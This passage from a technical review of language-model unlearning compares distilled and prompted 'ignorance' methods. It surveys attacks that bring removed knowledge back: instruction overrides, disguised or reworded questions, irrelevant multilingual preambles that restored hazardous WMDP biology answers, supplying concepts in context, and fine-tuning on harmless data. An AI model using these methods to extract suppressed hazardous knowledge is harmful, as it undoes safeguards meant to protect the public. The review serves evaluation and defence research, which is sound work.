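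The targets come from a teacher given one of two prompts, neither of which the student sees. For people the student should forget, the prompt includes a complete refusal as the only permitted answer, with instructions not to give, confirm, deny or guess the information. For people the student should still remember, the prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction to restate it. In both cases the teacher only has to repeat text it can see, which is much easier than acting ignorant.

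With the retain prompt, as in FASD, the teacher reads the correct answer and can teach the student facts it previously got wrong. A steady or rising score on retained questions is therefore partly the result of extra teaching. LEAF-OPD's retain teacher has no prompt, so it can only pass on what it already knew.

The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, with 5% of the people to forget.

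| Version | Multiple choice, forget | Open questions, forget | Fill in, forget | Multiple choice, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 59.20% | 0.645 | 54% | 60.70% |
| Fixed answers instead of the student's own | 57.00% | 0.372 | 48% | 60.31% |
| Equal weights | 24.00% | 0.192 | 18% | 59.67% |
| Random weights | 28.00% | 0.227 | 22% | 58.65% |
| CUSE | 11.20% | 0.129 | 10% | 60.51% |

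Training on the student's own answers made the largest difference. When trained on fixed answers, the student still chose the right option almost as often as the original model. The token weights also helped. Random weights were slightly worse than none, so the benefit comes from picking out the revealing tokens. Giving the weights more influence made the student forget more but began to harm the knowledge it was meant to keep.

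The method worked similarly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.40% to 13.60% on people to forget and from 68.30% to 66.17% on the other people. On CoVUBench, a test of forgetting copyrighted visual concepts, the method raised the share of identifying keywords missing from LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers from 3.75% to 99.23%, while the model's general ability with images barely changed (78.46% to 78.28%).

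*CUSE* doesn't report what either prompted teacher scores at inference, so it can't show what the training adds to the prompts. If MLLMU-Bench questions have four options, as in the FASD experiments, the student's 11.20% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The student may be losing marks by refusing to answer, as the prompted model did in the FASD experiments, or it may be avoiding an option it still recognises. *CUSE* also has no forced-choice test, which could help distinguish the two.

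## Does rewording the question bring the knowledge back?

The host can leave out an ignorance prompt, and a user can override it. A distilled student has no prompt to remove, but we can't infer from this how it will respond to questions unlike the ones it trained on.

The training objective averages over the training questions, so two students could match the teacher equally well on 100 plain questions about Harry Potter but differ when someone asks for the same facts in a quiz or a story. Only testing can show how well a student recognises a forbidden question in an unfamiliar form. Thaker and colleagues assumed honest users when they scored guardrails, so their scores don't help here.

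### Cancelling the instruction

Zhong and colleagues tested the advantage on Llama-3.2-3B by asking it 500 questions about Harry Potter, first normally and then with added text telling it to ignore earlier instructions. Lower scores mean less leakage.

| Model | Normal | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| With the ignorance prompt | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.27 |

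The prompt lowered the score by 35 points without the override, but by only 3 with it. Training lowered the score by about 34 points without the override and 33 with it.

This result supports the narrow claim that the student doesn't depend on an instruction a user can cancel. The student never had an earlier instruction for the override to cancel, so the result confirms a property that DUET has by design. It also comes from a single override text.

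Changing the format was a better test of how the student generalises. Zhong and colleagues turned questions into passages for the model to continue. The unchanged model scored 26.48 on the Harry Potter passages and DUET scored 7.14, so most of the forgetting carried over. DUET's score on unrelated passages also fell, from 65.75 to 55.26. A student trained on statements instead of questions did better on both, scoring 1.58 on the Harry Potter passages and 67.19 on the unrelated ones. The format of the training examples evidently affects where the forgetting applies.

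### The same questions in disguise

In their hardest test, reported in an appendix, Zhong and colleagues recast 100 Harry Potter questions as academic or creative requests, asked each one ten times, and had a model judge whether the answers revealed the fact. DUET leaked the fact in 35.62% of cases. Three other trained methods leaked it in 37.53% (FLAT), 39.76% (gradient ascent) and 43.91% (SimNPO, a variant of NPO). On the academic requests alone, DUET leaked more often than FLAT (36.18% against 30.79%).

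Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that DUET remains vulnerable. Their claim of robustness holds for cancelled instructions and partly for format changes, but not for disguised questions. They don't report this test for the prompted teacher, so it can't show whether training made the model harder to get around than prompting did.

The 35.62% leak rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how leaks are counted. If a question counts as leaked when any of its ten answers reveals the fact, a model that reveals it 5% of the time would leak on about 40% of questions, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. If every answer counts separately, 35.62% is much worse. Either way, FLAT had leaked almost nothing on the plain questions, so a good score there was little guide to the score on reworded ones.

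### Two verdicts on ELM

Gandikota and colleagues attacked ELM, their expert-novice method, with two automated searches for short strings that would make the model answer a question about an erased subject. The first search found no such string in more than 5,000 steps, but succeeded on the original model within 200. The second, faster search also failed on ELM. The researchers looked at the models' written replies to questions without answer options. They don't report how many questions they tried. Their sample outputs for RMU and RepNoise don't answer the question either, so this test doesn't distinguish ELM from those methods.

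Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable verdict in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They rewrote WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions as poems or conversations, removed the jargon, translated them, or put irrelevant text in front of them. On the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, rewriting and translating did little to raise accuracy. Two kinds of irrelevant text raised it to about 39%, and a third, in a language other than English, raised it to 57.3%.

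That 57.3% is the share of all questions for which the model wrote the right letter. The untouched Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% on the unmodified questions and the ELM version about 30%, so the added text restored about three quarters of what ELM had removed. (One table gives 18.3% for ELM on unmodified questions, but the other figures in that row duplicate those for a translation, so it is probably a mistake.)

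The effect also appeared in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jang and colleagues compared eight methods on that model, counting the option with the highest probability as the answer. The table shows six of these methods. PB&J, RR and TAR are other trained methods, and tinyMMLU is a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Method | WMDP biology | With the irrelevant text | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
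| PB&J | 32.3 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 37.2 |

Jang and colleagues point out that TAR and RepNoise may resist rewording partly because their general scores are low, since a damaged model has less knowledge to recover. This explanation fits PB&J and RR less well, because they kept as much general knowledge as ELM did and their scores still hardly changed when the questions were reworded.

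Irrelevant text contains no biology, so the extra right answers must draw on knowledge still in the weights. ELM had made that knowledge harder to use in the situations it trained on. Its student learned from short passages about the subject, and a long preamble in another language makes the input quite different from that training text. This explanation is a guess. Jang and colleagues leave the cause to future work and suggest looking at how the model splits such text into tokens.

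Both verdicts on ELM can be true, because the searches tried to make the model write an answer, while the multiple-choice test only required it to favor the right option. The searches also covered short strings rather than pages of ordinary prose, and Gandikota and colleagues note that they evaluated ELM only in English. A failed search doesn't rule out recovering the knowledge by another method, and one success is enough to show that it can be recovered. It would help to know what ELM models write when the irrelevant text comes before an open question.

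ELM is the only one of the eight methods that trains towards a target built from prompts. Its result shows that removing the prompt from the input doesn't by itself make forgetting robust. One example isn't enough to conclude that such targets generally produce shallow forgetting, and the study came out before DUET.

Scoring can also make knowledge seem to have returned. On unmodified biology questions, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B wrote a valid answer letter only 37% of the time and the right letter 14.3% of the time. With one set of translations, it wrote the right letter 17.6% of the time, but only because it wrote valid letters more often (52%). When Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options instead, accuracy was about 30% on both sets.

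### How much would an ignorant model leak?

When a model reveals a forgotten fact in response to a reworded question, the result is hard to interpret unless we know how a model that never learned the material would respond. *Nullify* (2026) provides that comparison for a method that steers a model's internal activity without changing its weights. The table gives the share of answers that contained the forgotten fact.

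| Type of prompt | Original model | Retrained without the material | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0.975 | 0.085 | 0.253 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.218 |
| Role-play | 0.434 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| Fill-in and multiple choice | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| Average of six adversarial types | 0.391 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Paraphrasing halved the original model's leakage, probably because the model had memorised answers to particular questions. A low score on reworded questions could therefore just mean that the rewording made them harder. The retrained model leaked on 21% of the fill-in and multiple-choice prompts, where options and surrounding text make the answer easier to guess. The steered model had exactly the same average leakage as the retrained model, but only because its higher leakage on role-play offset its much lower leakage on multiple choice.

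In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a second model to write adversarial questions about two of TOFU's fictitious authors and revise the ones that failed. On ordinary questions, models trained with four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, had looked almost indistinguishable from models that were really ignorant. Under attack they leaked 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning. RMU's resistance to fixed rewordings on WMDP therefore didn't extend to these attacks on TOFU. Simply translating questions into seven languages caused leaks only 2.95% of the time.

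These high rates call for some caution. A judge model scored each answer for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Human checkers agreed with the judge's verdict in only seven of ten cases. One type of prompt also includes a partly written text for the model to complete, which may give away some of the answer.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two prompt-based methods on ordinary questions but didn't attack them. Both methods scored near zero for forgetting when there were more authors to forget, so the researchers saw little point in testing whether the forgetting was robust. None of the four methods they attacked copies a prompted teacher.

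*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods also fail when the context includes earlier dialogue or corrections. Stronger unlearning helped but made the answers worse. The study used only multiple-choice questions, where corrections can help even a model that is guessing. With four options, a model that guesses again after being told its first guess was wrong will be right by the second try half the time.

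Newer scoring methods reflect that a questioner needs only one wording that works. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tests the model on several versions of each forbidden question, some with related material in the context, and keeps the worst result. For questions the model should still answer, it averages the results, since a paraphrase can lead to a different but equally good answer.

### Supplying the knowledge again

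All the tests so far are meant to recover something the model may still know. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Language models can learn from context, so a model that has forgotten a concept can use it again once someone explains it.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, and it needs the last two to recognise a zebra. A user can define a tiger in those terms under any name and ask about it. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $k$ the user's explanation, then for a forbidden question $x$

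$$\hat{M}(k, x) \approx M(x)$$

Even retraining from scratch without the material doesn't prevent this, because the argument already assumes perfect removal. The argument applies to both prompted and distilled models. A distilled student may be especially good at using the explanation if its retain training worked well, because that training is meant to preserve its ability to read and reason.

DUET's override test doesn't address this argument, because the override cancels an instruction and supplies no facts about Harry Potter. Zhong and colleagues cite the override as a weakness of in-context unlearning, but a student model could ignore every override like this and still answer questions about a plot summary that the user pastes in.

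How much the argument matters depends on what the user has to supply. Someone who types a private address into the prompt gains nothing when the model repeats it, and Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. The danger is greater when a short, harmless-looking description lets a model work out something hazardous that the user couldn't. If writing the description takes an expert, unlearning still keeps the knowledge from beginners. Shumailov and colleagues give examples but don't measure how much explanation a model needs.

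They conclude that developers who want to control what a model produces need to filter questions and answers as well as use unlearning. A developer who distils an ignorance prompt to avoid running a guardrail may therefore still need a guardrail. Filters also have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

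Shumailov and colleagues also consider teaching the model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits, so that it refuses even when a user explains the concept. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and refusals can reveal information. If a model refuses to give one chemical recipe but gives others, the user learns which one is dangerous. A student trained to copy a refusing teacher could reveal the same information, while one that answered like a real novice would not.

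## Is the knowledge still in the weights?

A model can answer every question as an ignorant one would and still store the facts. Researchers can test for this by trying to recover a fact from the numbers the model computes while answering, or by training the model a little further and measuring how fast the fact comes back.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that tries to predict the right answer from the activations $h_l$ of a single layer $l$. For a question with four options, it computes four probabilities:

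$$\text{Softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on some questions and test the probe on others, without changing the model. The *logit lens* needs no fitting. It sends the activations of layer $l$ straight to the model's own output step, skipping the layers in between:

$$\text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_l)\, W_u)$$

Here LN rescales the activations, and $W_u$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into logits. The result shows which word the model would output if it stopped at layer $l$.

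When a probe predicts the answers to new questions well, the activations must contain information about those answers. But a probe can fail even when the information is present, because it may be in a form the probe can't use. Suppose two activations have the same sign when a statement is true and opposite signs when it is false. The sign of their product gives the answer, but a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the two, and no weighted sum classifies all four combinations of signs correctly. The weights may also store a fact that the model doesn't retrieve for this question, so the fact never reaches the activations.

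Accuracy far below guessing also points to hidden knowledge, as it does on multiple-choice tests. On a test where guessing would give 50%, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found accuracy of about 20% in layers 18 to 27 after unlearning with a gradient-based method.

### A model trained to obey an order to forget

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on models that withhold a fact only when prompted to. They had in mind a company model that would share a fact with employees but not with outsiders. The prompt puts the word to forget between two special markers. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the marked word is "Paris", but answer as usual if it is "Japan".

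A model doesn't understand such markers without training, so the researchers minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(\text{forgot} \mid u_i, q_i) \; - \sum_{j} \log P_\theta(r_j \mid u_j, q_j)$$

where $u$ is the marked word, $q$ the question and $r$ the correct answer. The sum over $i$ covers questions about the marked word, and the sum over $j$ covers all the others. The training questions were about real authors. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B on new questions about authors and on general facts. "Forgets" is the share of questions about the marked word to which the model replied "forgot", and "answers" is the share of other questions it got right.

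| Method | Authors: forgets | Authors: answers | Facts: forgets | Facts: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction with five examples | 90.0 | 25.0 | 95.7 | 6.8 |
| Flipped answers in the prompt | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| Trained to obey the markers | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 42.7 |

The zeros are partly due to the scoring, which accepts only the word "forgot". The written instruction didn't ask for that word, and the flipped-answer prompt, adapted from Pawelczyk and colleagues, is meant to produce a wrong answer instead. With five examples, the untrained model learned to write "forgot" but did so almost regardless of the question. Training taught the model to distinguish the questions it should forget from the others, at least for authors. On general facts, the trained Llama model still refused too often, while Mistral-7B refused too rarely.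 It forgot only 46.2% of the time when it should have, and answered 74.4% of the other questions.

The author scores are all multiples of 5, so each may be based on about 20 questions. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 95.0 and 85.0 for what seems to be the same kind of model, so a gap of ten points means little. Scores on general tests such as HellaSwag hardly changed.

Takashiro and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last few tokens of the prompt. The lens showed "Paris" one token before the end, whether the marked word was "Paris" or "Japan". At the final token, "forgot" became the top prediction only in the last layer, and only if "Paris" was the marked word. The researchers therefore conclude that the model "pretends to forget".

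That description fits this model well, but its training made the outcome almost inevitable. The weights have to keep the answer because they must still produce "Paris" for other users. The finding is evidence about what may happen inside a model that follows an ignorance prompt, but much weaker evidence about a distilled student, which should never give the answer to anyone.

The study also includes a failed probe that can't mean the knowledge is gone. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the lens ranked the right answer first. On general facts, Llama-2-7B averaged 0.24 after they trained all its weights, 0.14 after low-rank training and 0.00 after they trained only the last layer. They interpret the zero as a sign of aggressive forgetting, but training only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they must still compute whatever they computed in the original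 model, and the lens failed to detect it. Even the higher scores are low, since by the printed formula 0.24 means the right answer came first in about one layer for every four questions.

### ELM and the linear probe

Gandikota and colleagues fitted linear probes to a distilled student as well, a Zephyr-7B model trained with ELM. ELM's training target exaggerates the difference between an expert prompt and a novice prompt. The probes did little better than guessing at every layer, on both biology and cybersecurity. They also failed on the RMU model, but they recovered more from the RepNoise model, especially about cybersecurity.

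The RMU result shows that a probe can fail to find knowledge that is still in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Łucki and colleagues in which training an RMU model on 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights. The same kind of probe also failed on ELM, so its weights could still contain the knowledge too.

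Gandikota and colleagues also measured the norm of the activations, which is the length of the list of numbers when we treat it as a vector:

$$\|h_l\| = \sqrt{\sum_i h_{l,i}^2}$$

On text about the erased subjects, both ELM and RMU produced unusual activation norms in the early layers. ELM's returned to normal by the middle layers, while RMU's stayed unusual to the end. The researchers suggest that this is why RMU writes gibberish and ELM mostly doesn't. That makes sense, because ELM changes only layers 4 to 7, and the later layers need familiar input to write fluent text. But we can't tell from the norms whether the knowledge is gone, because two vectors can have the same norm and contain different information, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do.

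### How hard did anyone try to retrain ELM?

Gandikota and colleagues also tested relearning by training the ELM version of Zephyr-7B further on the texts it was supposed to forget. Its multiple-choice scores partly recovered.

| Subject | Original model | After ELM | After retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.3 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 13% |

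The researchers conclude that an attacker can recover the knowledge, but with more difficulty than from an unprotected model. How much more depends on the attack, and they don't report the number of steps or the learning rate, which can make any model look robust if it is too low. They also don't run the same attack on RMU or on a model that never learned the material. The second comparison would show how much of the 12.5-point gain in biology was new learning.

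Jang and colleagues got 57.3% from the same model by adding irrelevant text, without any retraining, which suggests that the 42.2% reached by retraining was well short of what the weights contained. The two studies scored answers somewhat differently, but a 15-point gap is hard to explain that way. The retraining was evidently a weak attack that failed to recover some of the remaining knowledge.

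The override test that Zhong and colleagues ran on DUET changes only the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone copied the weights and trained them.

### Copying a teacher that really doesn't know

A prompted teacher knows the answers, so one might hope that a better teacher would solve the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best teacher possible, a model that had never seen the material. They trained small models from scratch so that they could control what each one had read:

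1. A *reference model* with 100 million parameters read a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
2. An *oracle* of the same design read only the English.
3. A copy of the reference model learned to match the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, using the KL divergence.
4. A student with random weights learned to match the oracle in the same way.
5. The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and reported the attacker's best result at each point.

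They ran a parallel experiment on arithmetic with a larger model, which had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

In both experiments, the students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero. Judged by their answers alone, both would have seemed as ignorant as the oracle. But at every learning rate, the student that started as a copy of the reference model relearned Korean and multiplication quickly, while the student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

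A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output on the forbidden subject is $g \times w$, where $w$ stores the knowledge and $g$ controls how much of it reaches the output. At the start, $w = 3$ and $g = 1$, so the output is 3, and changing $g$ affects it three times as much as changing $w$. If the output is trained down to zero in very small steps, using squared error, $g$ therefore moves faster than $w$. Training ends with $g = 0$ and $w = 2.83$, so the output is zero but nearly all of the stored knowledge remains.

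A new model with $g = 0$ and $w = 0.1$ also has an output of zero. If an attacker trains both models towards an output of 3, the output first rises at a speed proportional to $g^2 + w^2$. This sum is 8 for the model that once had the knowledge and 0.01 for the new one, so the old knowledge starts to return 800 times as fast as the new model starts to learn it. Real networks are far more complicated, but they can also produce an ignorant answer without losing what they know.

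This is a serious objection to distilling a prompted novice. In DUET, ELM and LEAF-OPD, the student starts from weights that already contain the knowledge, as the copied reference model did. Their training targets differ, but all reward the student for changing its predictions, and none directly rewards it for removing whatever corresponds to $w$. The oracle's predictions contained no Korean knowledge, whereas a prompted teacher often leaks what it knows. If even a near-perfect copy of the oracle relearns quickly, we should expect a near-perfect copy of a prompted novice to do so too, and a better prompt wouldn't change that. We should expect the same of Merchant and Levy's distilled model, whose teacher's ignorance came from a small model that had never seen the material.

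This is a prediction, because Lee and colleagues didn't retrain any of those students. Their models were very small, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training text, while the Harry Potter novels are a tiny part of Llama's. A few facts may also be easier to remove than a language. Still, anyone who claims that self-distillation removes knowledge has to explain why it would succeed with a prompted teacher when it failed with an oracle.

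### Why a fresh student is different

A student that starts from random weights has no stored knowledge to recover. It learns only from the teacher's predictions, so it doesn't acquire abilities that don't show in those predictions at all.

Developers usually don't have an oracle, since making one requires the retraining they want to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to give every token the same probability on forbidden text. After 100 steps, the model's loss had risen from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English. The researchers then trained a randomly initialized student of the same size to match this model on the full mixture of English and Korean.

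The fresh students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The results were weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. Lee and colleagues think the quality of the teacher affects the results. They didn't try a prompted teacher, but if they are right, a prompted novice could be a poor teacher even for a fresh student, because the student would learn the facts that the novice reveals by mistake.

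The drawback is that the fresh student trained for as many steps as the original model had, which gives up most of the compute savings that make unlearning attractive. However, the method needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could unlearn first with little extra compute.

### Damaging the weights on purpose

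Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They unlearn first, then damage the model's weights, and then train the damaged model to match the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight. In fact, shrinking with no noise at all also worked, and $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$.

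To measure the benefit, the researchers placed each model on a scale from the unlearned model, at 0, to one trained on perfectly filtered data, at 1:

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $P$ is performance on the forbidden task after relearning. More damage made the model more robust but took longer to repair. For language, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest setting, UNDO matched training on filtered data using 60% to 80% of the computation.

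Of the several methods compared, UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$ had the best balance between preserving permitted abilities and suppressing forbidden ones, under both short and long relearning attacks. The comparison included UNDIAL, which also distils a model into itself but doesn't damage the weights first. UNDIAL doesn't use an ignorance prompt, but it is the closest method in the comparison to the self-distillation methods that do.

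The results were less impressive on a real model. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and had to keep the damage light. The table shows its MMLU scores after repair.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The setting that had worked well on the small models left this one answering at chance level. At $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it removed so much general knowledge that the overall tradeoff was about the same as with other methods. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They expect a company with more computing power and the original data to do better. They may be right, but a repair using 20% of Gemma's two trillion training tokens would take 400 billion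 tokens, more than 1,300 times what they used.

Robust unlearning may therefore require a lot of compute. The same weights support many abilities, so removing one thoroughly could mean rebuilding a good part of the rest. Damaging the weights makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the amount of damage required probably varies with the model and the ability, so developers would still have to run relearning tests. In the arithmetic experiment, and presumably elsewhere, an attacker with enough data can also teach the subject to a model that never knew it, so no method can do more than slow relearning down.

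Some results from 2026 are more encouraging for methods that don't rebuild the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a term to RMU and similar methods that targets minor components of the model's internal representations. This lowered accuracy after retraining on all three datasets tested, including both WMDP subjects. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that how far the weights move from the original is a less informative guide to safety than whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forgotten material and spare the others. Random changes can move the weights a long way without affecting the ones that matter. UNDO shrinks all the weights alike, so targeting the relevant ones might reduce the compute it needs.

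### Harmless data and the words around a fact

An attacker doesn't need the forbidden material to bring it back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which harmless data works best. They had Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, using gradient ascent, NPO or a method called SCRUB. The test was whether the model would give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. Before the test, they retrained it on one of two sets:

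- Other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. These contain the forgotten names.
- The same kind of question about different authors, such as the full name of someone born in Taipei. These don't contain the forgotten names.

With all three methods, retraining on questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored none of the names, even though the answers contained them, but a few steps on different authors brought names back. SCRUB had suppressed the names fastest, but retraining on different authors restored them completely.

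To find out why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into its stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. They compared how unlikely each part had become:

$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

Each loss is an average negative log-probability. If the stock phrase has a loss of 6 and the name a loss of 2, the ratio is 3. A typical word of the phrase then has a probability of about 0.002, and a typical part of the name about 0.14. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so training was suppressing the phrase more than the name. Questions about other authors restore the phrase, and the name follows.

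Earlier researchers had found that training on text about the Harry Potter books revived forgotten answers better than training on unrelated text. When Yoon and colleagues gave each kind of text the same number of training steps, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well. Similar phrasing also helps to explain this result, because the filler was about as similar to the test questions as the Harry Potter passages were, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into another.

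Yoon and colleagues didn't test distilled students, but their result points to a likely weakness. A prompted teacher often corrects little beyond the first word of an answer, and DUET trains on that word alone. If the student has changed only how it opens an answer, harmless training that restores the opening could also restore the fact. Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse recovered the names far more easily than models trained with unlearning methods, which suggests that students that copy a refusing teacher would be vulnerable too. FASD might be more resistant because it lowers the probability of the name itself.

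Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions to vary them before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, which means that training suppressed names and phrases about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, none of the names came back during retraining. The model also forgot sooner, so training damaged it less, and its average score on the other authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. A developer could rephrase the questions for a distilled student just as easily.

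Retraining on harmless data is a risk for hosted models as well as published ones, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. A company can reject training data that mentions a forgotten author, but it has little reason to reject a list of other authors' names and birthplaces. The attack also takes little compute, since low-rank retraining, which changes only a small number of weights, brought the names back faster than retraining the whole model.
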